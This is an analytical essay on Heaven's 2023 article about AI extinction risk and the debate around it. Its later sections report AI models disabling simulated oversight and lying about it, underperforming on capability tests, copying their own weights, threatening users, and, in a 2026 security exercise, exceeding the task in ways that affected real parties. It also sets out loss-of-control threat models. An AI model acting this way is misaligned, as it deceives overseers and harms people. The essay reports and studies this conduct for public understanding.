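# "How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI": Will Douglas Heaven's 2023 article and its reception

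## What led to the article?

*MIT Technology Review* published "How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI", a feature article by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, in June 2023. In the months before, hundreds of scientists, executives and politicians had begun to warn publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day wipe out humanity. Heaven asked why so many people were giving these warnings at that time. He attributed them largely to the appeal of a frightening story, surprise at the chatbot ChatGPT and the interests of AI companies. He also presented the views of critics who thought the warnings obscured harm that AI was already doing.

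Heaven is senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, where his staff page, *Will Douglas Heaven*, lists his beat as new research, emerging trends and the people behind them. He was previously chief technology editor at *New Scientist* and founding editor of Future Now, a BBC website about technology and geopolitics. He has a doctorate in computer science and, according to SXSW London's *Will Douglas Heaven*, a master's degree in philosophy. In May 2023 he had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who had just left Google to talk about the technology's dangers. Heaven's own opinion is easier to find in later work than in the 2023 article, which relies heavily on other people's views. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) calls the smarter-than-human machine that can do everything a dream, "unmoored from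 reality".

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies, but people use the terms loosely. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that people who worry about runaway AI mostly mean extinction when they say "existential risk", while researchers of social harms also call threats to a particular person or community "existential".

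Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Heaven seems to treat the two as the same at one point, writing "superintelligence (or AGI)" in the text reposted in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme* (Low, 2023). The difference matters because the classic argument that people could lose control of AI starts with a machine that outsmarts everyone, not one that only matches a competent professional.

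A meme is an idea that spreads by being copied from person to person, whether or not it is true. "Wash your hands" is a meme in this sense. So the article's title does not strictly mean that existential risk is fictional, although it sounds dismissive because people also use the word for internet jokes.

### Two research communities

Two groups of researchers study what can go wrong with AI. AI safety researchers focus mainly on severe accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced systems. They work on how to give a system the goals its makers intend, supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, and keep a system reliable in conditions its training didn't cover. AI ethics researchers focus mainly on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discriminatory hiring, surveillance and misinformation, and on who holds power over the technology.

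Roytburg and Miller (2025) observe in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers tend to blame AI failures on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame a social system whose old inequalities the software reproduces on a larger scale. If a program rejected qualified women for jobs, safety researchers would look for the flaw in what it was optimising, and ethics researchers would ask whose past hiring decisions it learned from and who chose to use it.

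Bristow and colleagues think people in AI safety and AI ethics disagree partly because they differ on how likely AI that nobody can control is. Many in safety expect that someone will eventually be able to build it, while many in ethics put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. If you accept the first estimate, spending heavily on prevention looks like common sense. Bristow and colleagues also object, fairly, to the labels "safety" and "ethics". Discrimination by a police system is a safety matter for the people it targets, and how much weight to give future generations is an ethical question.

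To measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are, Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, first with keyword lists and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community, yet 51% of the authors counted as "mixed". The 51% probably overstates the overlap, since a single keyword from the other community's list was enough to make an author mixed, and only 9.5% of the papers contained keywords from both lists. Still, many people work across both communities. For instance, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, even without superintelligence.

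The friction between the groups is older than ChatGPT. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) warned that researchers who identified with "near-term" or "long-term" concerns, without examining the beliefs behind them, could misunderstand each other. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarized a paper by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who thought the field looked divided at times. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", under which the two sides would cooperate on projects both wanted without first settling their deeper differences.

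### ChatGPT and the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. OpenAI (2022) explained that it had adapted a model from a series that finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality, and the company used the rankings to push the model towards replies that people preferred. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and could show bias. The underlying technology already existed, but now anyone could hold a conversation with such a system. HISTORY.com Editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, write that it soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product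 in history.

In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, responded with an open letter dated 22 March, which newspapers reported a week later. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

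The letter's signatories asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace them, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation, though the letter does not contain the word "extinction". They also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. Their policy proposals included new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks for synthetic content. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known scientists, signed, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 31,000. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

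The angriest replies came from people whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote lists "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. The title compares such a model to a parrot that strings words together by probability without understanding their meaning. Bender pointed out that the four had written the paper in late 2020, more than two years before the letter. Gebru was then co-head of AI ethics at Google, and according to Fortune (2023), the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire her.

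The four published a joint answer, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on 31 March through DAIR, a research institute for AI ethics. They wrote that the harms of AI are already real and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted to regulate companies' conduct, with rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour, and saw concern about a future machine with a mind of its own as a distraction from that work.

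PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes them as agreeing with some of the letter's proposed measures but finding these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". Their main concerns were the exploitation of workers and the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also attacked the institute's longtermism, which PC Gamer describes as valuing far-future people over those alive today, and which Bristow and colleagues define more mildly as giving the two equal weight. Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected too, although her 2022 paper with Bucknall, which the letter also cited, is about existential risk.

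### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton had not signed the pause letter. On 1 May Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Hinton, then 75, had resigned from Google after more than a decade. In 2012 he and two students had built a neural network (a mathematical system that learns skills by analysing data) that learned to identify common objects in photographs. The work became a foundation of the current AI industry, and in 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with two long-time collaborators. He told Metz that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he worked at Google.

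Some readers took Hinton's resignation as a protest against Google. He denied this on Twitter the same day, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying that Google "has acted very responsibly". The DW report also attributes the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" to Hinton, whereas Metz's article attributes it to the pause letter, which Hinton had declined to sign. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he also said he was leaving partly because of his age.

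Hinton had changed his estimate of how soon machines might become smarter than people. He used to think it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) sets out his reasoning. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. By Hinton's figures, the models behind ChatGPT had between half a trillion and a trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. This suggested to him that the machines might have a better way of learning than the brain. Copies of a model can also share what each has learned almost instantly, which people cannot do.

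Two days after Metz's report, at an *MIT Technology Review* conference, Hinton explained how greater intelligence might turn into danger. He expected that someone would eventually give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a larger aim. He argued that because gaining more control helps with almost any aim, a capable system would soon find it a useful subgoal, whatever its makers had asked for. No experiment supported this argument, and Metz reported that many of Hinton's own students and colleagues called the threat hypothetical. Hinton's most immediate worry, ahead of extinction, was that the internet would fill with false photos, videos and text until the average person could no longer tell what was true.

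### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the one-sentence statement that prompted Heaven's article: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers in AI had signed by the day of release, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names the main groups:

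- the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- prominent AI scientists, among them Hinton, Bengio and Russell, along with professors from Chinese universities
- executives from Microsoft and Google, but no leaders from Meta
- experts on pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and public figures such as Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia

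The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also signed by people from outside AI safety, including Marian Rogers Croak, a vice president at Google's centre for responsible AI. The company chiefs are the more striking addition, since the pause letter had attracted few signatures from the leading labs. That letter had called for the labs to stop some of their work, while the statement made no particular demand of them.

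Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the specific risks or the remedies. He told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He chose the word "extinction" because, he told Heaven, "existential risk" would have worked like a Rorschach test, meaning many things to many people. CAIS did not want anyone to think the statement was about a ruined economy.

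The statement's brevity limits its use as evidence. It gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand over a century could sign it, and so could someone who expected disaster within ten years. The signatures therefore show that many well-informed people thought the risk deserved priority, but very little about how large those people thought it was.

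CAIS openly wanted the idea to spread. In the preface to the statement, it explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Hendrycks told Roose that many in the field had worried only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. In his June article, Heaven judged that the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in mainstream politics without seeming extreme, had shifted.

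## What does the article argue, and how was it received?

Heaven asked whether AI had really become more dangerous, and why the people who built it were now raising the alarm. He saw a familiar pattern, "AI doom follows AI hype", but conceded that this time felt different. Jenna Burrell, director of research at Data & Society, which studies technology's effects on society, told him that the voices of concern had become too loud to ignore.

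Heaven reported that the field was split. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had called the fears "preposterously ridiculous". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, thought them "an absurd use of our time". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, told Heaven there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950. "Ghost stories are contagious," she said. Burrell added that such talk skims over the serious harm AI has already done.

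According to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, LeCun accepted that AI would surpass human intelligence, though only after years, if not decades. But he found it ridiculous to think that such a system would escape human control.

Whittaker's comparison with 1950 is partly right, because nobody in 2023 had seen an AI system take over anything. But the case for worry starts with a claim about how capable machines can become, and the evidence on that had changed greatly since 1950.

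### The argument for losing control

Heaven traced the fear back to Alan Turing, and credited Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil with popularising the Singularity, a hypothetical date when machines outstrip human intelligence and take over. He took the basic argument from Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who had signed the CAIS statement. His version has three premises:

- It is possible that people will build a superintelligent machine that can outsmart all other intelligences.
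- It is possible that people will not be able to control a superintelligence.
- It is possible that a superintelligence will do things people do not want.

He concluded that people could build a machine that does things they do not want, "up to and including wiping us out", and be unable to stop it.

Heaven's conclusion does not follow from his three premises, because two outcomes can each be possible without being possible together, like heads and tails on a single coin toss. Suppose people could control some superintelligences, which occasionally misbehaved until someone stopped them, and all the ones beyond control turned out to be kind. The three premises would then be true and the conclusion false.

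Vold's own argument is better. Heaven dates her paper to 2017 and names her alone, but the text he quotes is a handbook chapter by Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, and it cites work from as late as 2020. Vold and her co-author, Daniel R. Harris, used four premises:

- It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over all other forms of intelligence.
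- If a system has such an advantage over human intelligence, people may not be able to control it.
- A system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals.
- AI systems are likely to converge on certain subgoals that conflict with human interests.

The word "if" matters because it ties the loss of control to the same system that has the advantage. Logical independence means that any level of intelligence can go with any set of goals. So if a machine is beyond control because of its intelligence, logic doesn't guarantee that it will be kind.

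The premise about subgoals is also necessary, because an unstoppable machine that only sent junk mail would be unwelcome but would not wipe people out. Vold and Harris explain that an ordinary aim could become lethal because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and people need those resources to live. Their best-known example, from philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, which ends up consuming what humanity needs to survive.

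So the fault lies mostly in Heaven's summary. He had only a few lines for an argument that Vold and Harris make over many pages, but he cut the words it depends on.

Vold and Harris also discuss weak points in the full argument. Several critics, including Steven Pinker, find it absurd that a superintelligence would pursue a narrow goal without regard to the consequences. Vold and Harris answer that skill at planning is different from caring about the right things, and that a machine that knew every fact about the world might still not know what it ought to do. They are less sure how much the failures of existing systems prove. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects may learn to dump the dirt and collect it again, but a far more intelligent system might not make the same sort of mistake. They also quote Bengio, later one of the leading signatories, speculating that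 a "wall-of-complexity" might limit every form of intelligence.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that disaster is possible. Vold and Harris described the danger from loss of control as "(very) low probability", though they said they were not trying to assign probabilities and did not work out a figure. They also considered the danger indirect, because in their scenarios a machine kills people by ruining their habitat or taking their resources. Vold signed the CAIS statement two years later. Unless she had changed her mind by then, she thought the risk was small and still wanted it to be a global priority.

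### Disasters without a superintelligence

Heaven noted that a disaster might not require a superintelligence, because "dumb machines" with too much freedom could also do great harm. He took his examples from *TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who had both signed the CAIS statement. Heaven described the paper as a taxonomy of existential risks, but its subject was "societal-scale" risks, a much wider class.

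Critch and Russell classify harms by who is responsible. They ask whether a single group created the AI and, if so, whether its members expected a major effect, expected harm, intended harm, or acted for a state. This gives six types of risk, ranging from harm for which nobody in particular is responsible to the use of AI as a weapon by states. An example of the first type is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

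One of Heaven's examples, from a story by Critch and Russell, is a chatbot that tells millions of people to drop out of college. The bot helps users talk about stress, and more than half of people aged 20 to 30 come to use it regularly. It often advises them to distance themselves from whatever is stressing them. Whole groups of friends hear the same advice and leave their jobs or courses together, so education suffers and unemployment rises. This would be a serious social problem, but humanity would recover.

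Their story about autonomous industries comes much closer to describing extinction. Companies automate management and then almost every other job, because firms that keep human workers cannot match their rivals' prices. Automated companies in construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without any human input. They pursue goals roughly copied from those of past business leaders, such as profit and market share. By the time people realise that farmland, drinking water and oxygen are running out, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down easily. Nobody in the story intends any harm, but the machines are hardly dumb, since software and robots that can do almost any human job would count as AGI on most definitions.

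Critch and Jacob Tsimerman write in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the 2023 taxonomy did not explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. That slightly understates what the 2023 paper covers, since humanity may perish at the end of its story about industries, but it confirms that Heaven's label was wrong. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the new taxonomy because people kept responding to warnings of extinction by asking "But how?" They describe routes to omnicide in which states, institutions, individuals or AI systems intend to kill, and one in which nobody does.

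Heaven also included a different worry from Hendrycks, who had studied how AI models misbehave on inputs unlike their training data. Hendrycks thought a system could be disastrous because it was broken rather than all-powerful. Given a goal, it might find "alien solutions" that no person would have considered.

### The string of what-ifs

Heaven's main objection, made in his own voice, is that these futures "rest on a string of what-ifs" and so sound like science fiction. He writes that Vold acknowledges this. He also quotes a passage saying that arguments about unprecedented events must be theoretical, and that nobody can check speculation about when or how they might occur.

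In the chapter, that passage is about the study of existential risks in general. It comes after a discussion of asteroids and nuclear war and before the argument about AI. Heaven quotes Vold and Harris's admission but leaves out the next sentence, where they conclude that it is still important to separate plausible scenarios from science fiction, even if the plausible ones are extremely improbable.

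A string of what-ifs weakens a story because every extra condition makes it less likely. Suppose the story requires that someone builds the machine, it escapes control, its goals clash with ours, and the clash is fatal. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 6% chance. If each had a one-in-ten chance, the sequence would have a one-in-10,000 chance. These numbers are only illustrations, but the result depends heavily on estimates that neither Heaven nor Vold and Harris provide.

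The objection also works better against one story than against a collection. Heaven had just described several separate routes to disaster, and the chance that at least one of them happens is higher than the chance of any particular one.

### Why the story spreads

Heaven next asked why more people than ever were taking these ideas "at face value". That phrase is loaded, since Vold had examined them premise by premise before she signed. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, told him that people talk about risk for different reasons, and that existential risk "has always been a good story". Whittaker compared the belief to religious fervour and said it had no basis in evidence.

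Under the heading "The doom contagion", Heaven recalled an earlier wave of alarm. After AI's successes in image recognition in 2012 and the board game Go in 2015, Stephen Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees and Elon Musk warned of existential risk. Heaven pointed out that none of them was an AI expert. Many of the people who signed the CAIS statement were AI experts, which makes the new wave harder to dismiss.

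Heaven interviewed Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab in 2011. In 2015 Ng had said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he told Heaven that he was "keeping an open mind", and that rapid progress had led scientists to rethink the risks. He was concerned about misuse, and mentioned a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that had briefly pushed down the stock market. But he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction.

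Heaven fairly called Ng "less sanguine", but Ng's tone had changed more than his opinion. A week after the CAIS statement, Ng wrote in an open letter, *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), that he did not understand how AI could lead to extinction. He thought that regulators who worried about AI launching nuclear weapons had less time for privacy, transparency and competition law. He kept an open mind largely because he respected Hinton, Bengio and others who disagreed with him, and he promised to talk to people who might explain the danger and report back. Critch and Russell mention a video in which Ng and Bengio together asked for concrete examples of how AI could cause harm, including extinction.

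Heaven's last explanation for the alarm was ChatGPT. Chollet said that people saw a sudden jump in AI's abilities as a sign of more jumps to come. Whittaker thought that talking to a chatbot made it seem human, which made other claims about AI easier to believe. Heaven puts both under "contagion", although revising a forecast after unexpectedly fast progress may be good reasoning, unlike being fooled by a fluent chatbot. He doesn't say how much of the alarm he attributes to each.

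### What companies gain and what people may overlook

Heaven wrote that there was "reason to be cynical, too." He argued that stressing long-term risks steers regulators away from discriminatory hiring and misinformation and towards hypothetical problems, and that inflating existential fears is good for business. Burrell suspected that the threat of real regulation had pushed people into taking a position. She said that a machine turning on humanity sounds terrifying but hasn't happened yet, so regulators can take it seriously without getting in the way of business.

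Chollet said that leading AI companies need the public to expect them to build AGI. He added that making people fear a technology is a good way to convince them that it is powerful. Whittaker also saw a benefit in presenting yourself as the creator of something more powerful than people.

These are opinions about motive. Burrell says she is guessing, and Heaven cites no internal document or company admission to support the charge. His reasoning shows why a company might want to encourage the fear, but it cannot explain why Hinton, who had left Google, or Vold, a university philosopher, shared it.

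Heaven then explained that the matter was more serious than marketing because budgets and attention are limited. People might overlook harms less extreme than nuclear war because they had decided that those harms "aren't the priority". Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told him that this was an important question when policymakers were increasingly treating AI as a matter of security and safety, a frame she considered too narrow. Heaven does not claim that anyone has already overlooked these harms.

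### Words and witnesses

Heaven's choice of words favours the sceptics. "Meme" sounds dismissive, and "contagion" suggests a disease. But sceptical ideas can be memes too. The story that rich companies are frightening the public for profit is easy to remember and satisfying to repeat.

Heaven describes CAIS as an "agenda-pushing research organization". This is accurate, since CAIS published its statement to change what people felt able to say. But he introduces the AI Now Institute only as a research lab that studies policy, although it also campaigns for its views. For example, *The AGI Mythology*, published by the institute, argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

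The selection of interviewees is also uneven. Up to and including Myers West's remark, Heaven interviews six people: Hendrycks, Burrell, Whittaker, Chollet, Ng and Myers West. Only Hendrycks represents those giving the warnings, and Heaven quotes him at two points, compared with four for Whittaker. For Hinton, Russell, Critch and Vold, Heaven relies on things they had already said or written. By that point, none of the signatories has answered the accusation that their fear is a matter of faith or commercial interest. Heaven does not ask about the sceptics' motives either, although LeCun, Gomez, Chollet and Ng all worked for AI companies or ran them.

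### The response

Heaven's colleague Melissa Heikkilä reused his title for an issue of the magazine's newsletter, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (Heikkilä, 2023), in which she introduced his article and then reported on a visit to Meta in Paris. LeCun told her that OpenAI was ahead of its competitors and wanted regulation so that it could "slam the door behind" it. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, called the debate "unhinged". Heikkilä pointed out that Meta also had a stake in the argument, because it had been slower than its rivals to release generative AI products and was relying on openly shared models to catch up.

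Pineau also made an argument that does not appear in Heaven's article. She said that a rational discussion of risk multiplies the probability of an outcome by its harm, and that people worried about extinction had in effect made the harm infinite, which left no room for any other subject. She is right that an infinite harm would outweigh everything else, however small its probability, but nobody has to believe in one to sign the CAIS statement. The statement places AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which governments routinely weigh against other priorities.

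Otherwise, the direct response was modest. MIT Technology Review put the article at the top of its weekly roundup on 25 June, and several websites reposted all or part of it, though not all of them shared Heaven's outlook. The Lifeboat Foundation filed the opening under "existential risks", while the blogger Jonathan Low introduced the article with a complaint that the technology industry had brought public distrust on itself. No prominent signatory seems to have answered Heaven by name, and the article received little attention in academic work.

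Whittaker's line about ghost stories was still being quoted in May 2024, when a neural network researcher used it to close a debate speech. The speech, *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, compared fear of AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God a sensible bet. The speaker credited Whittaker with the line, then repeated Heaven's remark about limited budgets and attention spans almost word for word without mentioning him.

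Other writers have continued to make similar arguments. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that people are asked to choose between apocalypse and redemption, and so to ignore data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives grow rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. In a 2025 article, Heaven wrote that the idea of AGI "is a lot like a conspiracy theory".

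## Do fear and commercial interest explain the warnings?

Heaven attributed the alarm to a good story, a persuasive chatbot and companies with something to gain. None of these is evidence that the danger is real. If there is no such evidence, it makes sense to look for a psychological or commercial cause of the belief. Whittaker drew this inference openly in the text that Low reposted. She saw no evidence, so she took the fear for a kind of religious fervour.

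Without that premise, the rest of the argument shows little. Smoke alarm makers profit from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. A motive matters when people have to take someone's word. If an executive says that an unreleased model frightens him, and nobody outside the company can examine it, his shares in the company are a good reason to discount the remark. But a financial motive is no reason to discount an argument that anyone can check, such as Vold and Harris's. So it matters a great deal whether Whittaker was right about the evidence.

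### The evidence in 2023

In 1950 the case for worry rested on reasoning alone. In a 1951 radio broadcast, when the first electronic computer was about six years old, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Heaven's 2025 essay quotes the passage.

By June 2023 researchers had working systems to study. Microsoft researchers who tried an early version of GPT-4 had published a paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a title that many in the field disputed. There was also evidence that AI systems could pick up aims nobody had given them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.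 It could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal. The report also describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Both cases were public before Heaven's article.

Whittaker's remark is therefore wrong as worded, even though nobody had seen a machine take control of anything. A chatbot that threatens to ruin someone but has no means of doing so falls far short of that, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse.

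### How much evidence a grave risk needs

The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics of the warnings ask for too much evidence. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about AI and, like Heaven's article, suggested that the fear helped technology companies.

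Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had damaged its rubber seals. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had warned against launching, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put the chance at about one in 100. Price concludes from such cases that people who want a project to go ahead will often attack the motives of those who warn against it, and that decision makers should ignore the attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice. Price also argues that the burden of proof should fall more heavily on those who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk, as it does on the prosecution in a criminal trial.

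He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. The comparison is shaky because AI has no obvious equivalent to a flight, which airlines repeat millions of times. A limit of one in 10 million would be a very different standard depending on whether it applied per year, per model, or to the whole technology.

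Price also considers "Pascal's mugging", the worry that anyone could demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but the dispute between the two sides is largely about those probabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method can determine the odds, and that some people's figures refer to extinction while others' refer to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Price has a good answer to people who would ignore the risk until it is proven, but his argument is much less help in deciding how much money to spend on it.

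Poor scholarship can also get noticed when attention is easy to get. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched two academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, they analysed 81. Many of the writers assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware, without explaining how better performance would produce a mind. Others calculated dates and probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict. One concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesswork look objective. Almost none of the writers discussed the chips, money and politics that any such future depends on.

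This is a serious criticism of much of the literature, but part of the criticism misses the main argument. A machine that turns everything into paperclips needs great skill and a bad goal, not feelings. The database search also relied on phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", so it would tend to miss technical experiments, like the one with the coin, whose authors had no reason to use those words. The sample is better evidence of how academics write about catastrophe than of how AI systems behave.

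### The evidence in 2026

According to a report by Bengio and colleagues, which drew on more than 100 experts, an AI system could escape human control only if it had the ability to undermine that control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the chance.

By February 2026 researchers had found early signs of the necessary abilities. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Some did worse on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. One copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers. Models had also become good at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

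The instruction "at all costs" encouraged misbehavior, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. They also reported that some experts found extinction plausible, while others thought that AI would never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch it in time.

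That assessment was soon out of date. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on an exercise in which it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. These actions were nothing like taking over the world, but they did have consequences outside the simulation.

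The same month, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against the intentions of a system's developers or users. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. But they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and thought the company's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light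 and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked for no redactions.

Their reason is less comforting than their conclusion, because a model whose safety depends on its weakness becomes less safe as it improves. Nobody has a settled way to measure the remaining danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says companies' training may have taught models only to do well on alignment tests. She wrote during a new wave of warnings in September 2026, which followed real incidents as well as arguments.

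### Who gains from the fear?

Companies may still profit from a fear that is partly justified. Burrell and Chollet had suggested to Heaven that talk of extinction distracted regulators from current products and made those products look powerful. LeCun made a more specific accusation, that OpenAI wanted to "slam the door behind" it. A rich company can follow rules that require expensive tests or licences more easily than a newcomer can, so a market leader might welcome them. LeCun asked Heikkilä whether people wanted AI systems to be transparent or to belong to a few companies on the US West Coast.

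*Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* (2023) quotes Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, who noticed that executives were happy to publicise existential risk together but much more reluctant to discuss the harms their tools were already causing. Salon (2024) found it contradictory that the investor Jaan Tallinn warned that the race to AGI could kill everyone but also put $25 million into Anthropic and led its first big funding round, worth $124 million. This looks like hypocrisy, although an investor who thought somebody would build AGI anyway might want to back the company he considered most careful.

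Commercial self-interest does not easily explain where the worry came from. Bengio and colleagues trace it to Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who all wrote about it decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Self-interest also does not easily explain why people with no AI company to promote signed the warnings. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the CAIS statement but was already uneasy about it two days later. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) wrote that he expected people to see new security risks coming long before they arrived. He did worry about catastrophe from AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world, but he added, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." His case is evidence against the idea that signatories were selling something, but it does not support the idea that they all feared a machine takeover.

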